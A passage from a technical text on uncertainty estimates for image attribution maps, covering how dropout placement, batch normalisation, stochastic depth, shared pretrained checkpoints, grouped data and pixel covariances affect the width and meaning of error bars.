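and the variance of each pixel's score is one part of the variance of the prediction. This works for LRP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up in this way (for Integrated Gradients, to the difference from the baseline's output). It fails for LIME and for sampling versions of SHAP, where the explainer's own noise enters the variance. The metrics test such things as whether the variance map is repeatable and whether blurring its top pixels makes the prediction more certain. A method could do well on all of them with error bars of entirely the wrong width.

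## Failures in convolutional networks and vision transformers

The formula for the dropout spread treats each hidden unit as a separate contribution to the score, but units in a convolutional layer are rarely separate. All the units in one feature map apply the same filter at neighbouring positions in the image, so they tend to have similar values. For example, a filter that responds to a golf ball's dimples is active across a patch of its map, so switching off a few units in that patch leaves most of the evidence for dimples in place.

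### Correlated activations

A feature disappears only if all its units drop out together. For $j$ units at dropout rate $p$, the probability of this is $p^j$, as *Don't ignore Dropout in Fully Convolutional Networks* (2019) points out. At a rate of 0.5, a 3 × 3 patch disappears once in 512 masks, and a 7 × 7 feature map about twice in $10^{15}$.

Gradients behave the same way. *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks* (2014) notes that when training drops one unit, that unit's gradient becomes zero but the gradient through its strongly correlated neighbour remains. At test time, the pixels that feed the dimple filter therefore get nearly the same attribution under every dropout mask. The SD map has low values at those pixels whether or not the network has good reason to rely on dimples.

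A small calculation shows how much narrower. Suppose all 49 cells of a 7 × 7 map have the value 1 and the next step averages them. If each cell drops out independently at a rate of 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,49}} \approx 0.05.$$

If the whole map drops out as one piece at the same rate, the standard deviation is 0.33, seven times as large. The weights and dropout rate are the same in both cases, so the width of the error bar depends on what the analyst treats as one unit.

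*Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks* introduced spatial dropout, which randomly keeps or removes each feature map as a whole. Ghiasi, Lin and Le (2018) proposed *DropBlock*, which removes square blocks from the maps. It is the same as ordinary dropout when the block is one cell and amounts to spatial dropout when the block is as large as the map. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 76.5 percent without any of these methods, 76.8 percent with ordinary dropout, 77.4 percent with spatial dropout and 78.1 percent with DropBlock.

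Those figures concern training. Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout*, left the same random removal on at test time to estimate uncertainty. They argue that ordinary Monte Carlo dropout is badly calibrated in convolutional networks because its samples are too alike. They took 30 samples per picture and compared the results with an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

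| What drops out | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Single units | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| 3 × 3 blocks | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Whole feature maps | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Whole layers | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.5 | 5.0 |

Zhang and colleagues searched for the best dropout rate separately for each method, so a higher rate alone does not explain the advantage of dropping larger pieces. But on SVHN, an easier set of house-number photographs, dropping single units worked about as well as dropping blocks.

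This is good evidence that unit dropout understates uncertainty in predictions, and the argument about correlated gradients suggests that it does so in attribution maps too, but the experiment did not measure any maps. Structured dropout also has a drawback for a classifier already in use, because retraining with it may change the maps. Ghiasi and colleagues compared class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, and found that networks trained with DropBlock tended to highlight several regions of a picture, while a network trained without it tended to highlight only one or a few. Error bars from a classifier retrained with DropBlock may therefore not apply to the original classifier's maps.

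### Batch normalisation

Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel (one feature map) to a standard mean and variance. During training, they compute the mean and variance from the current batch of images and keep running averages of both. At test time, they use the running averages.

Dropout changes the variance that these layers measure. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, work out by how much. If an activation has mean $c$ and variance $v$ across pictures, then dropout at rate $p$, with the usual rescaling of the survivors, leaves the mean at $c$ but raises the variance to

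$$\frac{v + p\,c^2}{1-p}.$$

At a rate of 0.5, dropout doubles the variance if the mean $c$ is zero and triples it if $c^2 = v$, where $v$ is the variance without dropout. A network trained with dropout stores the larger value. When dropout is turned off for testing, the variance falls back to $v$, but the normalization layer still divides by the standard deviation stored during training, and the error can grow from layer to layer.

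Li and colleagues put dropout at a rate of 0.5 directly before the last batch normalisation layer of each block in four kinds of network. They then tried to repair the damage by running the training pictures through the finished network again, with dropout off, to re-estimate the stored statistics. These are the error rates on CIFAR-100, in percent:

| Network | No dropout | Trained with dropout | After re-estimating |
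|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet | 23.7 | 32.5 | 26.6 |
| DenseNet | 22.6 | 31.5 | 27.0 |
| Wide ResNet | 19.2 | 21.1 | 20.7 |
| ResNeXt | 17.8 | 19.0 | 18.2 |

Since re-estimating changes no weights, the improvement in the last column must come from the statistics. The damage was much smaller when a convolutional layer separated the dropout from the batch normalisation, especially in wide networks.

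With Monte Carlo dropout, the mismatch affects the ordinary network, whose map the error bars are supposed to accompany. The stored batch normalization statistics were collected during training with dropout on, so they suit the sampled networks but not the ordinary one, which runs with dropout off. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, proposed updating the stored variances with dropout off. This corrects the mismatch in the ordinary network but creates one in the sampled networks, because no single set of statistics fits both.

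Repairing the stored batch normalisation statistics by re-estimating them also changes the attribution map, because at test time the layer divides the gradient by the stored standard deviation. Halving a channel's stored variance multiplies the gradient through that channel by 1.41, and cutting the variance to a third multiplies it by 1.73. Some channels therefore gain influence relative to others, and the highlighted regions can shift even though the weights are the same.

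Switching on dropout is worse in a network trained without it. Batch normalisation's stored variance is then $v$, but the activations in the sampled networks have two or three times that variance, so part of the SD map reflects the network's response to badly scaled signals. Putting the whole network into training mode doesn't help, because batch normalisation then uses statistics from the current batch, and the attribution map for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

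Li and colleagues' simplest solution is to apply dropout only after the last batch normalisation layer, just before the final softmax. At a rate of 0.2, this slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet. However, this placement has a serious limitation for attributions.

### Dropout in the final layers only

Many convolutional networks already have this arrangement, or no dropout at all. Ghiasi and colleagues observe that designs of their time rarely used dropout, and those that did mostly placed it in the fully connected layers at the end. The original ResNet has none. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) is a recent example of late dropout. Its network traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina and applies dropout only to the last feature maps before the output layer.

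To see what such dropout can express, let $h_1(x), \dots, h_D(x)$ be the features that the convolutional layers pass to the final layer, and $w_k$ the final layer's weight on feature $k$ for the chosen class. The mask $m_k$ is 0 if feature $k$ drops out and 1 otherwise. Apart from a constant, the class score is

$$S_c(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{D} \frac{m_k\,w_k}{1-p}\,h_k(x),$$

and its gradient at pixel $i$ is

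$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k=1}^{D} \frac{m_k\,w_k}{1-p}\,J_{ki}, \qquad J_{ki} = \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian of the convolutional layers, which lists how strongly each feature responds to each pixel. Those layers contain no dropout, so $J$ is the same in every sample, and only the weights on its rows change. The standard deviation at pixel $i$ is

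$$\mathrm{SD}_i = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k^2\,J_{ki}^2}.$$

Suppose one feature responds to a pixel on the ball with strength 0.6 and to a pixel on the grass with strength 0.2. At a dropout rate of 0.5, each mask either removes both responses or doubles both, so the ball pixel counts three times as much as the grass pixel whenever the feature is kept. A retrained network might have learned a feature that responds more strongly to the grass, but no mask can produce one. The spread across masks therefore reflects different weightings of the features the network has, and leaves out uncertainty about which features it should have learned.

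ResNet18 has 512 features at this point, while a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Every sampled gradient map is a weighted sum of the same 512 maps, however many masks the analyst draws.

The result extends to other explainers. For Integrated Gradients, each feature's Integrated Gradients map replaces its row in $J$. If the network ends in several fully connected layers with dropout, the masked weight becomes the gradient of those layers with respect to feature $k$, and $J$ stays fixed. This covers the standard design of VGG-16, the network Fischer and Schneider used. Their LRP rule also passes relevance down through the convolutional layers in fixed shares, because those shares depend only on weights and activations before any dropout. Bykov and colleagues avoided the limitation in their digit experiment by using dropout in the convolutional part too.

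Grad-CAM takes a few more steps. Let $A^k$ be feature map $k$ of the last convolutional layer, with $Z$ cells. ResNets average each map into a single feature, $h_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}$, so the gradient of the score is the same at every cell of map $k$. That gradient is Grad-CAM's weight for the map,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{m_k\,w_k}{(1-p)\,Z},$$

and the attribution at cell $(a,b)$ is

$$L_{ab} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k\,A^k_{ab}\Big).$$

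The mask affects the attribution map only through $\alpha_k$. If a feature map peaks on the grass below the ball, it peaks there in all 100 samples. If every feature map is zero at some cell, the SD map is zero there too, even if other training runs would have put the strongest evidence in that cell.

Late dropout can still be adequate for predictions. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tried four dropout placements in three convolutional networks on cropped photographs of traffic. Dropout directly after the convolutional layers was efficient for classifying the object but not for locating it. Dropout among the early features worked better for simulated rain, and dropout in the last layers worked better for fog and unusual objects. These experiments did not test attributions, and a final-layer method can have a good calibration score even if the Jacobian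 never varies.

In Maganti's comparison, 30 dropout samples were worse at finding wrongly labelled pixels than six flips and rotations of the image. The chance that a wrong pixel had a higher uncertainty than a correct one was 0.72 for dropout and 0.88 for the flips and rotations. Placing dropout late in the network may partly explain the gap, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of placement because dropout varies the network while flips and rotations vary the image.

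### Dropout and stochastic depth in transformers

Vision transformers avoid the batch normalisation problem because they normally use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from the current image alone. The concern with using Monte Carlo dropout on them is whether the network was trained with dropout.

A downloaded vision transformer may contain dropout layers whose rate is zero, in which case switching them on changes nothing and the SD map is zero everywhere. Training recipes differ in their use of dropout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the vision transformer in 2020, used a dropout rate of 0.1 when training on ImageNet and no dropout when training on a much larger private collection of photographs. DeiT, a widely used recipe for training on ImageNet alone, omits dropout and uses stochastic depth at a rate of 0.1. Swin, a transformer that computes attention inside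 small windows of the image, also relies on stochastic depth, with higher rates for larger models.

Raising the dropout rate by hand in a network trained without dropout produces a spread of attributions, but the Bayesian argument for Monte Carlo dropout doesn't cover this case. Ordinary training fits only the full network to the data, whereas dropout training finds weights that fit well on average over all the masks.

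Suppose a network's output should be 1 and is the sum of two hidden contributions. Contributions of 5 and −4 fit perfectly, as do 0.5 and 0.5, so training without dropout favours neither pair. Dropout at a rate of 0.5, with the kept contributions doubled, gives outputs of 2, 10, −8 and 0 for the first pair and 2, 1, 1 and 0 for the second. The average squared errors are 41 and 0.5, so training with dropout would strongly favour the second pair. If a network trained without dropout ended up with the first pair, turning dropout on afterwards would give a standard deviation of 6.4 instead of 0.7. The larger figure would reflect cancellation between the two units, which training without dropout does not penalise.

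Stochastic depth is the natural substitute where a recipe already includes it. Transformers and ResNets consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction $F_l(x_l)$ to its input $x_l$. Stochastic depth skips the correction at random:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \frac{b_l}{s_l}\,F_l(x_l),$$

where $b_l$ is 1 with probability $s_l$ and 0 otherwise. Monte Carlo stochastic depth leaves the skipping on at test time. Zhang and colleagues' "whole layers" were residual blocks of this kind. They also found that skipping the blocks that shrink the feature maps harmed the uncertainty estimates, so they never skipped those at test time.

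For attributions, it has one clear advantage over final-layer dropout. By the chain rule, the Jacobian from the first block to the last is a product of factors

$$I + \frac{b_l}{s_l}\,\frac{\partial F_l}{\partial x_l},$$

one for each block. Skipping a block changes its factor and the inputs of all the later blocks, so the features' responses to the pixels really do vary between samples. A standard ViT-B/16, with 16 × 16 patches and 12 layers, has 24 such corrections, two per layer, and so about 17 million possible sub-networks. All of them still share the weights from one training run.

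In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (April 2026), Müller, Rögelein and Stache extend the Bayesian argument to stochastic depth. As with dropout, the argument requires training with the random skipping on and a weight penalty. They concede that the penalty only stands in for a term of the objective that is not well defined here. They tested three object detectors: the convolutional Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8x, and RT-DETRx, which is partly a transformer. Even in RT-DETRx, they skipped only convolutional blocks that extract features, not attention layers.

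Because the detectors were pretrained, Müller and colleagues fine-tuned them with the random layers active. With only minimal fine-tuning, the models tolerated drop rates of only about 0.01. This is direct evidence against switching on randomness in a pretrained network without fine-tuning it.

After proper fine-tuning, stochastic depth had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than dropout on YOLOv8x (0.035 versus 0.060) and RT-DETRx (0.073 versus 0.088), but a larger one on Faster R-CNN (0.247 versus 0.213). Dropout kept slightly more detection accuracy on all three models. The selected set-ups often differ in drop rate, in the layers affected and in the confidence threshold for counting a detection, so small differences mean little. The study measured only predictions, not how attribution maps vary under stochastic depth.

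Where dropout acts inside a transformer may matter too. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, published in March, varied this in 19 text models, including members of the BERT and GPT-2 families. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. The models had to judge whether an answer to a factual question was right and whether a continuation of an everyday scene was plausible. The average accuracies over 100 dropout samples were:

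| Dropout rate: attention / feed-forward | Factual questions | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

Caiado and Hahsler conclude that dropout damages memory but barely affects reasoning. The second column can't support that conclusion, because right and wrong continuations were equally common and the models were at chance from the start, so their accuracy had no room to fall. In the first column, heavy dropout did somewhat more damage in the feed-forward part than in attention. Even the mild setting lowered the accuracy of a RoBERTa model tuned for question answering by 24 percentage points. If a dropout sample can no longer do the task, its attribution map isn't much use as an ensemble member.

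These are language models, and the tests again cover only predictions. For some vision explainers, though, the effect of dropout placement can be derived without an experiment. Attention rollout, a method specific to transformers, builds its map using only the product of the attention matrices of successive layers. If dropout acts only on the final classifier, these matrices never change, so the map doesn't change either and the SD map is exactly zero. For input gradients, the derivation for convolutional networks applies unchanged, with the transformer's final representation of the image as the features $h_k$.

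### Ensembles that share a pretrained checkpoint

Training 30 vision transformers from scratch is rarely practical, so people usually download one pretrained network and fine-tune it several times with different seeds. These networks all start from the same weights and tend to end with similar ones.

*To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) describes networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint as ending up in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss. The paper's ensembles improved when their members explored more of the basin, but got worse when the members left it, because they lost the benefit of pretraining. *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) also treats the shared basin as a limit on how much an ensemble can explore.

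*Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) reports that repeated fine-tuning runs of the text model BERT differ in the starting weights of the small task-specific layer, the order of the data, and dropout. The weights usually move little from the pretrained checkpoint, and averaging the runs' predictions brings only marginal gains.

*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that networks confined to one basin can largely match an ordinary deep ensemble if they also learn from the outputs of networks in other basins. A single basin can therefore contain diverse networks, but this method of finding them requires training networks in other basins first.

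For attribution maps, the effect of sharing a checkpoint $P$ follows from splitting the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_P\big(\mathbb{E}[R_i \mid P]\big)}_{\text{between checkpoints}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{Var}(R_i \mid P)\big]}_{\text{between fine-tuning runs}}.$$

An ensemble fine-tuned from one checkpoint can show only the variance in attributions that comes from fine-tuning. If pretraining accounted for three quarters of the total variance, the values in the ensemble's standard deviation map would typically be half as large as those across separately pretrained networks. Adding more fine-tuned members would not correct this underestimate.

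The extreme case is to freeze the pretrained network and train only a new final layer. Each member's gradient is then the same Jacobian $J$ multiplied by that member's own final weights, so the members differ only in how they weight shared features, as under final-layer dropout. Re Depaolini and Hasson's ensembles were close to this case. The weak agreement they found across architectures comes closest to measuring the problem for attributions, but the architecture changed along with the pretrained weights, so the checkpoint's effect can't be separated from the architecture's.

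A cleaner test would pretrain one architecture several times with different seeds, fine-tune each copy several times, and compare how much the attribution maps vary within and between copies. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) found that, with little data, networks pretrained separately in this way made better ensembles for prediction than repeated fine-tuning of one network, but it did not compare attribution maps.

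The narrower error bar is still right for someone who will keep fine-tuning the same checkpoint and wants to know how much the next attribution map might change. It is too narrow only for claims about the data, which shouldn't depend on the choice of checkpoint.

### How explainers behave on the two architectures

An explainer that works well on a ResNet can fail on a transformer. In an August benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 explainers on eight public pretrained networks with the same 1,000 photographs. One of their measures, Max-Sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution map across three slightly altered copies of a photograph, averaged over all the photographs. Lower values mean more stable maps.

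| Explainer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 16.4 | 73.5 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.2 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.79 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.09 | – | – |

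ResNet-50 is convolutional and the other three are transformers. VarGrad adds noise to the image, as SmoothGrad does, but computes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. Attention rollout is very stable, but its maps are nearly flat and locate objects little better than chance.

This test measures the effect of noise in the input, which bootstrap, ensemble and dropout error bars all leave out. The network's weights never change, so the test doesn't directly measure the effect of retraining. The 73.5 for VarGrad doesn't mean that its maps vary 73.5 times as much between seeds, or across any other source of variation that an SD map covers.

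The largest averages also come mostly from a few pictures. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 with 100 photographs, the mean was 18.1 but the median was only 2.0. The worst photograph scored 523, which contributes 5.2 to the mean. The median for Grad-CAM was 0.24, so Grad-CAM++ is still less stable on this network, by a factor of about eight. Nishankar and colleagues give no median for VarGrad on Swin-B, but they say a handful of pictures dominate its mean as well. All the figures come from a single random seed.

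A convincing explanation for the instability of Grad-CAM++ in ViT-B/16 is that the method weights each location by a ratio of higher derivatives whose denominator can pass close to zero. Every patch in ViT-B/16 attends to every other patch, so the denominator collects many terms of both signs that can cancel. In Swin-B, where attention stays within windows, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were almost equally stable. For VarGrad, there is only a hypothesis that noise interacts badly with the hard edges of Swin's windows.

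Small differences between networks might push the same denominator towards zero, and Grad-CAM++ maps would then also vary wildly across an ensemble. Computing the maps for a few members would show whether this happens. If it does, one extreme member could determine most of the SD map, and the median and percentiles would be safer summaries.

The implementation also needs checking. Plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 averaged 1.94 in the main test and 0.27 in the repeat. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer. Researchers who mix two Grad-CAM implementations in an ensemble study could easily mistake such a difference for disagreement between networks.

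Some methods from earlier studies can't be applied to most of the networks in the benchmark. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, has suitable rules for only one of the seven transformer designs, and the standard LRP software ran on none of the eight networks. Rankings of explainers by how well they locate objects also agreed only weakly across networks, with an average correlation of 0.35, so Woerl and colleagues' ranking, with top-layer Grad-CAM as the most reproducible, may not hold for transformers.

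Woerl and colleagues measured only convolutional networks, so their finding that depth lowers the signal-to-noise ratio comes only from those networks. Apicella and colleagues' image experiments used only a small ResNet. There appear to be no comparable figures for vision transformers trained from separate starting weights, and no tests of whether standard deviation maps from Monte Carlo stochastic depth resemble those from an ensemble of the same transformer.

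## Independence assumptions built into the error bars

Most error bar calculations add variances or multiply probabilities, which is correct only when the quantities vary independently. Quantities computed from images seldom do, because neighbouring patches resemble each other, many images come from the same patient or video, and the scores of nearby pixels are correlated. Ignoring these dependencies can change the attribution map itself or make an error bar several times too narrow.

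### Patches replaced without regard to their neighbours

LIME and common SHAP estimators choose replacement patches independently of what remains in the picture. Standard LIME software covers each region with a flat colour independently with probability one half. With 50 regions, only about one altered picture in 84,000 keeps 40 or more of them. LIME gives more weight to altered pictures that are close to the original, but almost all the pictures it generates are roughly half covered. SHAP with background examples fills the gaps from another photograph, so an altered picture may show half a golf ball joined to part of a parachute.

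Training never constrained the network's output on such pictures, yet the attribution depends on it. Suppose two neighbouring patches can each be dark (0) or bright (1), and in real photographs they always match. The network computes

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 4\,x_1(1-x_2).$$

The second term is nonzero only when the first patch is bright and the second is dark, which never happens in a real photograph. Suppose both patches are bright in the picture being explained, while in the background examples both are dark half the time and both are bright the other half. The average output is 0.5 with neither patch fixed, 3 with only the first fixed, 0.5 with only the second fixed and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley formula then gives the first patch 1.5 and the second −1. If the replacements had kept the patches matched, each patch would have received 0.25.

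Running SHAP for longer does not reveal the bias. With 10,000 background examples, Merrick and Taly's interval for the first patch would be about 1.5 ± 0.03, which accurately measures the sampling noise but not the bias.

Retraining the network reveals part of this effect. Another network trained on the same photographs might have any number in place of the 4. If that number had a standard deviation of 4 across networks, the first patch's score would have a standard deviation of 1, even though the networks agreed on every real photograph. An ensemble's SD map can therefore include disagreement about pictures that never occur. But a response that all the networks share, such as a higher score for "parachute" whenever a flat grey square appears, affects the mean map without adding to the spread.

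The usual correction is to draw the missing patches from their distribution given the patches that remain, for instance with an inpainting model. This adds the inpainting model's own errors and changes what the attributions measure. If the network were $f = x_1$, this conditional version of SHAP would still give each patch 0.25, although the second has no effect on the output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues described this as a choice between explaining the model and explaining the data. Caraker and colleagues prove that retrained models can still rank correlated features in opposite orders under conditional SHAP if the features have equal causal effects.

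### Images that come in groups

The bootstrap treats the $n$ training images as $n$ independent draws from a population. Near-duplicate photographs, frames from the same video and scans of the same patient break this assumption, so the interval is usually too narrow.

For a simple average, the size of the error is easy to work out. If the images come in groups of $m$, and two images from one group have correlation $\rho$, the true variance is

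$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

times what the ordinary bootstrap reports. The colonoscopy data of Wickstrøm and colleagues had 912 images from 36 patients, or about 25 per patient. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 13, so the interval would be 3.6 times too narrow. In Roddan and colleagues' data, all 5,000 frames of one tumour type came from six patients. The same correlation would make them worth about 12 independent frames. A network is not an average, so these figures indicate only how large the problem could be for attribution maps.

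The correction is to resample whole groups:

1. Assign every image to a group, so that images in different groups are close to independent.
2. Draw as many groups as the data set contains, with replacement.
3. Add all the images of each drawn group to the training set, twice if the group came up twice.
4. Train a network on the result and compute its map for the chosen picture, as in the ordinary bootstrap.

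Resampling single images leaves a given one of the 36 patients out entirely less than once in 100 billion resamples, whereas resampling patients leaves each one out 36 percent of the time, so a typical resample lacks 13 of them. If the map for a polyp depends on one patient's unusual lighting, only resampling patients is likely to show it. The patient whose picture is under study should stay out of the training data, since otherwise the maps will also vary with whether the network trained on that patient.

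The right grouping depends on the claim. Frames belong to videos, videos to patients, and patients to hospitals. Grouping by patient suits a claim about new patients at the same hospitals, while a claim about new hospitals requires grouping by hospital. Photographs collected from the web may have no group labels, so the analyst first has to cluster near-duplicates by similarity.

Resampling only a few groups gives a crude interval. Six patients allow only 462 different resamples, which contain four distinct patients on average, so the loss of distinct examples described earlier becomes a loss of whole patients. The weighted bootstrap that Jain and Bates prefer is easy to adapt to grouped data by giving all images of one patient the same random weight, and every image stays in the training set. But no weighting scheme can make six patients represent the population well.

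### One coin per unit in a dropout mask

Monte Carlo dropout needs its masks to be independent of one another, so that $K$ masks count as $K$ draws. The doubtful assumption lies inside each mask, where every unit gets its own coin flip. If $w_h$ stands for the weights leaving unit $h$, the approximate posterior is a product,

$$q(W) = \prod_h q(w_h),$$

with no dependence between the weights of different units. The correlated activations of the previous section are a separate problem, because they concern the signals in the network and not what the data say about its weights.

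Suppose one hidden unit responds to a golf ball's dimples and another to the grass, and every golf ball in the training set lies on grass. The two contributions have to add up to 1, but the data do not determine how they divide it. If the posterior for each contribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a high value for one always goes with a low value for the other. With learned contributions of 0.5 each, a dropout rate of about 0.26 reproduces the 0.3 exactly. The other quantities still come out wrong:

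| Standard deviation of | Posterior | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Dimples | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Grass | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Dimples plus grass | 0 | 0.42 |
| Dimples minus grass | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Even when a dropout rate gives both cues the right error bars, it overstates the uncertainty about their total, which the data determine, and understates the uncertainty about which cue matters more. The second error is more serious for an attribution because people read a map mainly to compare its parts.

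Dropout also cannot change the sign of a unit's contribution in a network with one hidden layer and no ReLU, because a mask either removes the contribution or enlarges it by a fixed factor. If the posterior for a contribution were normal with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.5, about 42 percent of it would be negative, but dropout would produce only zeros and positive values.

Dropping units in blocks does not help here because it makes units vary together, whereas the dimples and the grass need to vary in opposite directions. A Gaussian approximation with covariances between the weights can represent this trade-off. Separately trained networks can too, if some come to rely on dimples and others on grass.

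### What an SD map leaves out

Even a good ensemble loses the trade-off once someone reduces it to an SD map, which leaves out the covariance between each pair of pixels across the $K$ members:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(R_i^{(k)}-\bar R_i\big)\big(R_j^{(k)}-\bar R_j\big).$$

The SD map contains only the square roots of the diagonal entries $C_{ii}$ (here with $K$ in place of $K-1$). For the total score of a region $A$, the variance is the sum of all the entries whose pixels both lie in $A$:

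$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i\in A}R_i\Big) = \sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in A} C_{ij}.$$

Suppose a region has 100 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. In the covariance matrix, the diagonal contributes 100 to the variance of the region's summed score, and the 9,900 off-diagonal entries contribute 0.3 each, or 2,970 in all. The total variance is 3,070, which gives a standard deviation of about 55. Someone who had only the SD map and assumed independence would report 10. Averaging over more pixels hardly helps, because the standard deviation of the mean score is 0.554 with 100 pixels and would still be 0.548 with infinitely many.

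When the region is the whole picture and the explainer is conservative, meaning that $\sum_i R_i^{(k)} = y_k$ for every member $k$, the sum equals the variance of the prediction. That identity came up with DropConnect, and Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, use it to explain uncertain predictions. To derive it, take each member's deviation from the average prediction. That deviation is the sum of its pixels' deviations, and squaring the sum produces every pair of pixels:

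$$s^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (y_k-\bar y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\Big(\sum_i \big(R_i^{(k)}-\bar R_i\big)\Big)^2 = \sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}.$$

Bley and colleagues derive the same matrix starting from $s^2$. They write $s^2$ as a weighted sum of products $y_k y_l$ of two members' outputs, and attribute each product to pairs of features by multiplying the two members' maps. The weighted sum of these map products is $C$. Multiplying the maps is a reasonable choice, and it gives zero to any feature that every member's map scores as zero. The total of $C$ follows from arithmetic alone, but each $C_{ij}$ depends on this choice, so it is one possible account of what a pair contributes to the uncertainty.

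The LRP rule that Bley and colleagues use is only approximately conservative, because it also assigns some relevance to the network's bias terms. Input gradients and Grad-CAM are not conservative at all. Their covariances still give the right variance for a region's total score, but summing them over the whole image does not give the variance of the prediction.

In the 100-pixel example, the diagonal of the covariance matrix accounts for only 3 percent of the variance of the total attribution. The diagonal can also overstate that variance. In the earlier ensemble, where half the networks attribute the prediction only to the dimples and half only to the grass, each region has a variance of 0.25 and the covariance between them is −0.25. The diagonal sums to 0.5, but all four entries sum to zero because the networks all make the same prediction. An SD map shows two uncertain regions, but not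 that the networks differ only in how they divide a fixed total between them.

Caraker and colleagues show that conservation forces errors to trade off between features when the total of the scores is fixed. If $m$ scores have equal variance $\sigma^2$, equal pairwise covariance and a fixed total, each pair must have covariance $-\sigma^2/(m-1)$. Compared with independent errors, this doubles the variance of the difference between two features when $m = 2$ and has almost no effect when $m$ is large. The total is fixed in repeated runs of KernelSHAP on one network with one background set. It varies across an ensemble because different networks give different outputs, so conservation does not force errors within a region to cancel there.

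### Diagonal and marginal summaries

Nobody can read a matrix of all pixel pairs, so Bley and colleagues reduce it to one number per feature in two ways. The diagonal summary keeps $C_{ii}$ and drops every pair. The marginal summary splits each pair's covariance equally between its two features, which amounts to adding up a row of the matrix:

$$r_i^{\text{marg}} = \sum_j C_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, y).$$

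The marginal values sum to $s^2$, and a feature's marginal value can be negative if its score tends to offset the rest of the prediction. The diagonal values are never negative, but they generally do not sum to $s^2$.

Bley and colleagues compared the two on seven regression data sets of tabular or time-series data, including house prices, wine quality and electricity prices. They used ensembles of ten fully connected networks and, separately, ten dropout samples of one such network at a dropout rate of 0.1. For each of the 100 test cases with the most uncertain predictions, they replaced the features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the variance of the prediction. The better the ranking, the faster the variance falls and the smaller the area under the curve. They drew the replacement values conditionally on the features still in place, which reduces the problem of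 unnatural inputs.

| Method | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| LRP covariance, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| LRP covariance, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Gradient × Input covariance, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Gradient × Input covariance, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| LRP applied directly to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Gradient × Input applied directly to the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
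| Integrated Gradients of the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Sampled Shapley values of the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |

Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. The figures are averages over the data sets. The diagonal summary beat the marginal one in 27 of 28 comparisons. The exception was LRP with a deep ensemble on a robot-arm data set, where the scores were 0.375 and 0.372.

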